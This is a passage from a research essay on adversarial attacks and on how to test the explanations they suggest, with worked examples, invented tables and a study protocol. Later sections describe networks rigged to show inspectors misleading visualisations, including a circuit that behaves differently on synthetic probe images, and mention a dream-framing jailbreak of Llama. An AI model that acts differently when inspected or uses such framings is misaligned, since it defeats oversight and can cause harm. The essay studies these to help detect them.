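To rule out a difference in budgets, researchers can measure the size of the finished changes in the same way for both attacks, then plot success against size. Comparing the settings of the two searches isn't enough. Sato and colleagues also tried a version that moved each word only in its single best direction. Unrestricted attacks lowered the error rate from 7.05 to 6.12 per cent, but this version lowered it only to 6.64, losing more than half of the benefit. Barham and Feizi also allowed one direction per word and kept about 95 per cent of the benefit, but they used a larger step size,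 25 instead of 15. The methods differ in other ways too, but someone who read only one of these papers could badly misjudge how much of the benefit the restriction removes.

Which attack looks stronger also depends on how the change is measured. On ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner looks stronger than the grouped attack if the budget is the length of the change, but much weaker if it is the number of altered values. It would be sensible to report both measures.

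Attacks probably often fail because the search misses a change that would work. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* compares ATOS with the older homotopy attack on CIFAR-10, using the hardest label as the target. The homotopy attack succeeded on 51 per cent of images and ATOS on all of them. The largest change to an image averaged 0.069 for both attacks, and they changed a similar number of pixels (160 for homotopy and 172 for ATOS). Most of the homotopy attack's failures were therefore probably failures of the search. More computing time wouldn't obviously have helped, because the homotopy attack already took thousands of times as long as ATOS.

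Comparing a readable attack with a weak unrestricted search causes the opposite error, understating how much strength the attack loses by being readable. In the ATOS row of the table, grouping raises the number of pixels needed to fool the network by a factor of 6.8 over the single-pixel version of ATOS. The factor would be only 1.7 if the baseline were an older single-pixel attack, which needed 393 pixels.

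Researchers can check for a search failure by running both searches for longer, from more starting points, and with at least one method that doesn't follow gradients. If the readable attack keeps getting stronger, they haven't yet measured how much attack strength is lost to readability. They can also plant a readable flaw in the model and see whether the search finds it. If it doesn't, the search can't show that other readable flaws are absent.

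Showing that no strong readable attack exists is harder, but if the set of possible changes is small, someone can try them all. A 240-word film review with ten candidate replacements for each word has 2,400 possible single replacements, and running the classifier on each would show whether any of them works. Someone could also try each entry of a sparse dictionary at a few strengths, but not every combination of entries. Larger sets would require a mathematical proof. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the best-known provable guarantees typically cover changes even smaller than imperceptible ones, so they wouldn't help with a visible patch.

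### Attacks that must work on many inputs

Restricting an attack can make it stronger on inputs that the search never used. An attacker who wants one patch to work on every photograph has to optimise it on a sample, and an unrestricted patch can overfit to the peculiarities of that sample.

An invented linear example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each photograph's gradient has a part that all photographs share, with length 1, and a part of its own, with length 3, in a random direction. The attacker averages the gradients of four photographs. The shared part stays intact, while the others partly cancel and leave a remainder of about 3/√4, or 1.5. An attack of length 1 along this average has a gain on new photographs of

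1/√(1² + 1.5²) = 0.55.

Now suppose that a restriction leaves only ten of 1,000 dimensions, and that the shared part lies entirely within those ten. About a tenth of the remainder survives, because √(10/1,000) is 0.1. The gain on new photographs rises to

1/√(1² + 0.15²) = 0.99.

On the four original photographs, the unrestricted attack is still stronger, with a gain of 1.80 compared with 1.01 for the restricted attack, but it uses most of its budget on features that other photographs don't share. With a sample of 100 photographs, the unrestricted attack would gain 0.96 on new ones, and the restriction would hardly matter. A restriction that excluded the shared features would reduce the gain on new photographs to zero, however many photographs the attacker had.

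This may partly explain why the generator's patches beat the pixel patches in 2021, though an easier search could also explain that result. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern across models. They made attacks on one ImageNet classifier and tried them on six others, counting a success when the target label was among the classifier's top five guesses. The grouped attacks succeeded 25 to 28 per cent of the time and Carlini–Wagner 15 to 25 per cent. The grouped changes were also longer, but length alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a third attack, whose changes were about twice as long as the grouped ones, succeeded only 16 to 27 per cent of the time.

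### The case for attacks built only to succeed

Calling a model robust means claiming that no change within the budget will make it fail. A single successful attack refutes that claim, whether or not anyone can describe it, and real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to changes that people can describe. Suppose a readable attack fools a classifier on 5 per cent of images and an unrestricted attack fools it on 95 per cent. The classifier's accuracy under attack is then at most 5 per cent, but someone who ran only the readable attack might have reported 95 per cent.

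Past defences give good reason to take this seriously. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, researchers evaded ten methods for detecting attacks. They later found that seven of nine defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on obscured gradients, and defeated all seven. A model with obscured gradients still fails on nearby inputs, but an attack that follows the gradient gets stuck before it reaches them. In a further study, researchers broke all thirteen defences they examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020.

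Researchers responded with standard sets of stronger attacks. The best known, AutoAttack, combines four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models that had seemed reliable did significantly worse against AutoAttack. The paper also warns that measured robustness is very sensitive to the attack's settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats a widely used checklist that includes adapting the attack to the model, trying several kinds of attack, and confirming that each search has converged.

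Even the standard sets of attacks can miss failures. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes classifiers with extra "dummy" classes that act as decoys. A standard attack targets whichever wrong label is easiest to reach, which is usually a dummy. It then stops as if it had succeeded, although it has done no harm. The test therefore overestimates the model's robustness, because an attack that avoided the dummy classes could still do real damage.

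Full-strength attacks have often missed a model's failures, so when an attack restricted to readable changes finds none, that is little evidence that the model is robust. Readable attacks still belong in a robustness test because they sometimes succeed where an unrestricted search gets stuck. The tester should run both kinds and count an image as safe only if every attack on it fails.

### The case for readable attacks

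Unlike a list of failures, one true rule about when a model fails might let a developer predict hundreds more, including failures on ordinary inputs that nobody has attacked. The rule may also suggest what to change in the training data.

In an example with invented numbers, two researchers attack the same classifier using 1,000 photographs of vans. One uses a success-only attack and fools it on 900 of them, each time with a different pattern of noise. The other uses a readable attack and fools it on only 400, but the changes suggest that the classifier labels a van with an orange stripe "ambulance". The researchers then collect 500 new photographs of vans and leave them unaltered.

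| Invented example | Success-only attack | Readable attack |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs fooled | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Rule | None | Orange stripe → "ambulance" |
| New photographs the rule picks out | None | 200 of 500 |
| Errors among those picked out | – | 120 of 200 |
| Errors among the rest | 135 of 500 | 15 of 300 |

The classifier gets 135 of the new photographs wrong, and the rule picks out 120 of them. Choosing 200 photographs at random would have caught about 54 of the errors. The developer can add striped vans with correct labels to the training data and check whether the 120 errors go away. In this example, the rule is well worth a loss of 50 percentage points in attack strength, at least to someone who wants to fix the classifier's everyday mistakes.

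The rule's value depends entirely on the classifier's results on the 500 new photographs. If the classifier had mislabelled only 10 of the 200 striped vans, the same rate as for the others, the readable attack would have been weaker and its explanation wrong. The repaired classifier might still fail on all 900 of the noisy photographs.

The best objection is that developers can repair a model without understanding its failures. Adversarial training works even when the attacks are meaningless noise, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes it as still robust in practice after years of attempts to break it.

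But such repairs tend to be narrow. The same paper notes that protection against one kind of attack doesn't carry over to others. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern even for ordinary image damage. Training on blurred photographs raised a classifier's accuracy on new blurred ones from 64.9 to 75.3 per cent, but barely changed its accuracy on noisy ones. A developer who knows which feature causes an error can collect examples that cover that feature more widely. In practice the two approaches overlap, because readable attacks can also supply training examples. Training on the images DASH found, for example, improved PaliGemma.

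### Using both in sequence

Researchers can resolve much of the disagreement by running a success-only attack first. It gives the best available estimate of the worst case and shows which classes or behaviours are easiest to break. A readable search usually needs a target. SNAFUE, for instance, needed each pair of classes specified in advance, and an unrestricted attack could supply those pairs.

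The researchers can then run the readable search on the weakest cases and compare the attacks it finds with the worst case at the same budget. If a readable attack comes close, its parts are good candidates for an explanation. If even a thorough search falls far short, the main weakness may have no short description, and it's better to say so than to publish a neat rule that covers a small part of it. After any repair, they should run the success-only attack again. If the readable failure is gone but the worst case is unchanged, the repair has fixed a real error but hasn't made the model robust.

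Combining several readable methods may help too, though the evidence is thin. In the 2023 trojan survey, the images from all nine tools together helped people only slightly more than those from the best single tool, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the difference isn't statistically significant. Their better argument for having several tools available is that different tools succeeded on different trojans, in ways that were hard to predict.

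### Changing the model instead of the attack

Researchers can also make attacks readable by retraining the model instead of restricting the attack. Attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers often produce changes that people can recognise. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) shows images optimised to activate a neuron in several versions of a network. The images had recognisable textures when the network was trained on attacked inputs, but not when it was trained normally. Training the network to keep its explanations stable under attack gave similar textures.

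According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), several studies have found that images optimised on adversarially trained networks also influence human judgements, and even responses in the visual cortex of monkeys. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to steer an image generator towards a chosen class, because following the classifier's gradient should add features that look like that class to a person.

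*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a mathematical reason for part of this. If an attack may change every pixel by up to ε, then for small changes the error under attack is about

L(x) + ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …),

where the g's are the gradient's values at each pixel. Training on attacked images therefore penalises the sum of their absolute values. Take two gradients of length 10, one with 100 values of 1 and the other with a single value of 10. The sums are 100 and 10, so training strongly favours the concentrated one. Concentrated sensitivity is just what makes a short attack cheap in the linear example, so adversarial training may lower the price of readability by changing the model. The argument explains why fewer pixels matter, but not why those pixels form something recognisable.

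Robust models are still far from seeing as people do. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that after more than a decade of work, the changes that fool networks still don't fool people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tests adversarially trained models on "controversial stimuli", images designed to expose disagreements about what they show, and concludes that robustness doesn't guarantee human-like categories. A change that looks meaningful to a person may therefore mean something else to the model.

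The larger problem is that readable changes found this way explain the retrained model, not the original. The changes also differ between robust models. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* used ATOS to make two highly ranked robust networks classify the same photograph as a snail, and the changes looked different for each network.

Gao and colleagues provide limited evidence that retraining leaves a model's features mostly intact. They used sparse autoencoders to compare how each photograph and its blurred copy activated a classifier's features. The similarity between the two was almost the same before and after training on blurred images, and they infer that the training didn't fundamentally change what the model represents. But they trained a separate autoencoder for each model, so equal similarity doesn't show that the two models use the same features.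 Blur is also much milder than an optimised attack, so training against worst-case changes may alter the features far more. A rule found in a robust model is still worth trying on the original model, for example with a copy/paste attack.

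## How to test the explanation an attack gives

Someone who sees coloured circles in the bee-to-fly patch still has to check that the circles, rather than some faint texture inside them, fool the classifier.

### The residue test

The most direct check is to split the change into the part that the description names and everything left over, then run each alone:

δ = n + r,

where n is the named part and r is the residue. Suppose someone describes an attack on activations as "more legal language". Then n is the part of δ that lies along the direction for legal language, and r is the rest. For the patch, someone who has read only the description could draw plain coloured circles, which serve as n. To get r, the researcher could turn the original circles grey and blur their outlines but leave the fine texture alone. This split is only approximate, since grey circles are still partly circles.

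The success rates in this table are invented.

| Whole attack | Named part alone | Residue alone | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 70% | The description leaves out most of the attack |
| 90% | 85% | 5% | The description accounts for nearly all of it |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | The two parts mostly work together |
| 90% | 85% | 85% | Either part is usually enough |

With rates of 90, 30 and 70 per cent, the description does not account for the attack. The named part adds 30 percentage points when it acts alone, but only 20 when the residue is already there. The average is 25, so on this reckoning the description explains 25 of the 90 points and the residue the other 65. (This average is known as the Shapley value, and the shares it gives always add up to the total.)

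Success rates can mislead here because a model's answer flips only once the rise in its error reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 4, and the part of the attack that the explanation names raises the error by 3 and the rest raises it by 2, neither flips the answer alone, though together they do. The researcher should therefore record the rise in error as well as the number of wrong answers.

The residue may also be stronger only because it is larger. If n is half as long as δ and at right angles to r, then r is 87 per cent as long as δ. Scaling n up to the length of δ and testing it again makes the comparison fairer. If the enlarged n works, the named direction can cause the error, even though it contributed little to this attack.

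### Five more tests

Even when a named part makes up much of an attack, the name may be wrong. Circles drawn as examples also have a particular shade and size, so a part named "circles" may reflect those instead. Similarly, a direction labelled "legal language" may represent formal writing in general. Other tests can expose such mistakes.

The best test of an explanation is to write down a prediction about fresh natural inputs before trying them. The prediction should specify which inputs will fail, how often, and what result would count against the explanation. This test, of which a copy/paste attack is one version, can refute the claim that the feature matters outside the optimised attack. Karvonen and colleagues score claims about prompt edits with a rule that would also suit attack research. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage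 points and as false if it moves by at most 15. They exclude cases in between and edits that change several things at once. Their false claims are ideas that the investigating agent had thought worth testing, so a claim can't score well just by sounding plausible.

The researcher can then remove the named feature from both the attack and natural inputs that fail. If the errors continue, the feature wasn't necessary, but it may still be a cause. Méloux and colleagues give an example in which two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters. But forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that A does matter. Removal is therefore most informative alongside a test that adds the feature.

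Comparing an attack with random changes of the same size can show that its content doesn't matter. If a random vector of the same length causes the error as often as the "legal language" vector, the model is just easy to disturb. For a pasted object, the comparison is with an unrelated object of the same size in the same place.

Repeating the search from new starting points tests whether the explanation is the only good one. If an attack on a van classifier produces an orange stripe in 18 of 20 runs, the finding is fairly stable. If the stripe appears in 2 runs and the other 18 find different changes that work equally well, the stripe may still cause errors, but it isn't the reason the model is fragile. The 800 or so steering vectors that all made a model write code are an extreme case. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit, not just the one the software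 returned.

Blind description tests whether the researcher saw a feature only because they expected it. People or models who don't know the target class describe the attack, which is mixed in with attacks on other classes. If ten people each choose from eight equally likely options, four or more will be right by luck only about 3 per cent of the time. This figure assumes their mistakes are independent, but a misleading picture tends to mislead everyone. For example, 99 of 100 people failed to pick out the fork trojan. So it's usually better to collect descriptions of many attacks than to show one attack to many people.

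### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In a 2009 brain scan, a dead salmon seemed to respond to human emotions because the analysis included many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance.

Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, a language model. They trained simple classifiers to tell from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. At every layer, the classifiers did far better than guessing, which people would normally take as a sign that BERT represents sentiment. But their accuracy at each layer was not statistically distinguishable from that of classifiers trained on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The random copies did well because much of the information is already in the words and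 remains after passing through untrained layers.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with sparse autoencoders. A language model described each dictionary entry, and the researchers scored the description by how well it predicted where the entry was active. In many settings, entries from random networks scored about as well as entries from trained ones, especially in the larger models. The descriptions of the random networks' entries could still be correct, because many of those entries responded to just one or a few tokens. Such an entry is easy to describe, but its description doesn't show what training taught the network.

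Méloux and colleagues conclude that an explanation is a statistical estimate, and that researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against alternatives. Their basic test runs the same method on B randomised networks and counts the number, k, that score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048), just low enough to meet the usual 5 per cent threshold. For an attack, the score could be the share of blind describers who name the feature, or the success rate of the predicted copy/paste attack.

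A pixel attack on a network with completely random weights would probably produce only noise, so a trained network would pass this comparison easily. But an attack that uses an image generator would probably still produce nameable objects, because the generator draws little else. If so, people's ability to name what they see is evidence about the generator, not the network. A tougher comparison is a network trained in the same way on data without the suspected link, such as data with no orange-striped ambulances. Méloux and colleagues also suggest partly trained networks and networks with only some layers randomised. Each comparison tests a different alternative, so the researcher should say which one they used.

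### Correcting for the attacks that nobody sees

Attack researchers often generate dozens or hundreds of probes and show the best. This is a sensible way to find ideas, but it makes the best probes look more effective than they are. Suppose 100 patches all have a true success rate of 20 per cent, and a researcher tries each on 50 photographs. The best will appear to succeed about 35 per cent of the time, by luck. On new photographs it will succeed about 20 per cent of the time. So researchers can't use the same photographs both to choose a patch and to show that it works.

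Even with fresh photographs, testing many explanations raises the chance that a false one passes by luck. If 50 false explanations each have a 5 per cent chance of passing and the tests are independent, at least one passes about 92 per cent of the time. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each explanation needs a p-value of 0.001 or lower instead of 0.05. Under the formula above, that would take at least 999 randomised networks.

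The researcher can use fewer controls by applying the same selection to them. On each randomised network, the researcher makes 50 probes, picks the best in the same way as on the real network, and records its score. Comparing the best from the real network with the best from each control is a single test, so 20 controls are enough again. The correction works only if it covers every choice the researcher made, including abandoned settings and discarded target classes. Readers need to know how many probes there were, so "the best 10 of 300" is much more useful than "10 examples".

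### Visual explanations that someone has rigged

Random weights can produce a false explanation by accident, and someone who controls a network can produce one deliberately. People often name a neuron by looking at the photographs that activate it most strongly. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained an image classifier so that goldfish appeared among these top photographs for many neurons in a layer, whatever those neurons had detected before. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. They also made the top photographs for gender-biased neurons look more balanced, though the classifier's bias barely changed.

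The optimised images for the same neurons changed little, so comparing the two kinds of picture would have exposed the manipulation. But optimised images can be manipulated too. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit that detects whether the network is processing a photograph or a synthetic image. A feather neuron responds normally to photographs, but for synthetic images the circuit substitutes a different neuron's response, so the optimised image for the feather neuron shows a donut. Accuracy dropped from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With another method, they made all 512 units in a layer produce nearly the same optimised image without changing accuracy.

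Anyone inspecting the network could notice the added parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this by changing only the existing weights. They trained the network so that the gradient points towards a picture they had chosen, all along the route an image search normally takes. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to that picture, only 0.5 per cent of the original distance is left after 50 steps. On small networks, the search reproduced the chosen picture almost perfectly. On a ResNet50, it reproduced features such as a Dalmatian's eyes and fur but not the picture's layout.

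A patch attack uses much the same kind of search, so a developer trying to hide a flaw could plausibly redirect it too. To do so, the developer would need to know where searches usually start, which is another reason to vary the starting points. Predictions about natural photographs are harder to rig, because the developer would have to change how the model behaves on them.

Geirhos and colleagues found that even ordinary networks process optimised images largely along different paths from natural ones. This is more worrying than sabotage by the people who trained a model, which few researchers need to worry about. The finding suggests also checking whether a patch that seems to show a traffic light activates many of the same units as photographs of traffic lights do. If it doesn't, the patch may resemble a traffic light only to people.

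### Automated readers of activations

Researchers have begun to train language models to describe activations in words. Such a model could give a blind description of an attack on activations, but it can also introduce its own errors.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. An encoder reduces the model's activations at each token to 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and a decoder answers the question using only these concepts. In one test, prompts tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder identified the harmful request 50 per cent of the time, while every other method stayed below 30 per cent. On a different trick, the decoder's score more than tripled when it was no longer limited to a few concepts. The researchers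 tried three wordings of the question and kept the best one for each method and trick, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

This design lets people check an answer against the concepts behind it. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. But the same description also mentions full stops, so the concept might be active on almost any text. Counting how often it is active on harmless prompts would help to test this. There is better evidence for the decoder's explanation that Llama draws on the concept of dates when it says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, because earlier researchers had corrected this error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

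*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method that explains activations in ordinary English instead of with a dictionary of features. One model describes an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations, and the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the text or the model's behaviour.

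Written descriptions of a model's activations can be informative and still contain many false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four released tools that produce such descriptions in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Using only the descriptions, a judge model answered 79 to 86 per cent of classification questions correctly, but the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the descriptions' claims. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. Some unsupported claims may still be true of the activation, which could contain a guess about what comes next, but this explains wrong names less well.

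More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved. The reward can allow this because, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early reader whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, even though simple classifiers classified the same activations better.

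Editing a description gives a more independent test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description saying that even numbers were rewarded, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and converted both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two activations to the model made it choose odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link, but not that the activation contained a belief about rewards, since the added vector might act like a new instruction.

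Readers have been less helpful for finding causes. When Karvonen and colleagues tested one of these autoencoders on natural errors, its descriptions explicitly named the cause for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that performance on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stopped improving early in training, and that none of the researchers' changes to the method helped.

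A reader's failure to report a feature is also weak evidence that the feature is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines readers that answer questions about activations and can miss particular concepts even when the activations contain them. These readers also give no measure of confidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) got the best results by listing the possible answers and having the reader score each one. An attack researcher could have the reader score the suspected feature and several decoys in the same way.

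One useful control is a model that sees only the input text, because *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that on some tasks the activations add nothing beyond that text. Another is a description of the activation before the attack, since a feature that appears in the descriptions from both before and after can't be what the attack changed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes errors easier to spot by first reconstructing the source text, which a person can read, and then having a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction.

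### What fluency and plausibility scores miss

A plausibility rating measures how well an explanation fits what people already expect. Like a fluency score, it doesn't test what the attack does to the model, so a false explanation can score as well as a true one, and may score better if the true one is surprising.

During training, the autoencoders' descriptions became more informative, but the writing got worse. Lek and colleagues therefore use separate judges for usefulness, support in the source text and writing quality, and the judge of writing never sees the source.

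Factual accuracy isn't enough on its own either, because a reader can improve it by saying less. A test should also give an explanation credit for what it rules out. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Using the reward only for the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate without this problem. "Something about the image's colours affects the classifier" is similarly hard to refute, but it would do little to help anyone predict an error.

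### A short protocol

A researcher with little time should at least run the residue test and write down one prediction about natural inputs. A fuller study could follow these steps:

1. Before starting, fix the budget, the number of attacks to make and the rule for choosing which to explain. Set aside inputs that the search will never use.
2. Run the search from at least 20 starting points and keep every result.
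3. Mix the chosen attacks with attacks on other classes, and have people or models who don't know the targets describe them.
4. Turn the most common description into a prediction about natural inputs. State the expected failure rate and the result that would refute it.
5. On the reserved inputs, run the whole attack, the named part, the residue and a random change of equal size. Record both the wrong answers and the rise in error.
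6. Add the named feature to natural inputs that lack it and remove it from those that have it, changing as little else as possible.
7. Repeat the search, selection and description on control networks, and compare the best result from the real network with the best from each control.
8. Publish the number of attacks made, the predictions that failed and any other descriptions that fit equally well.
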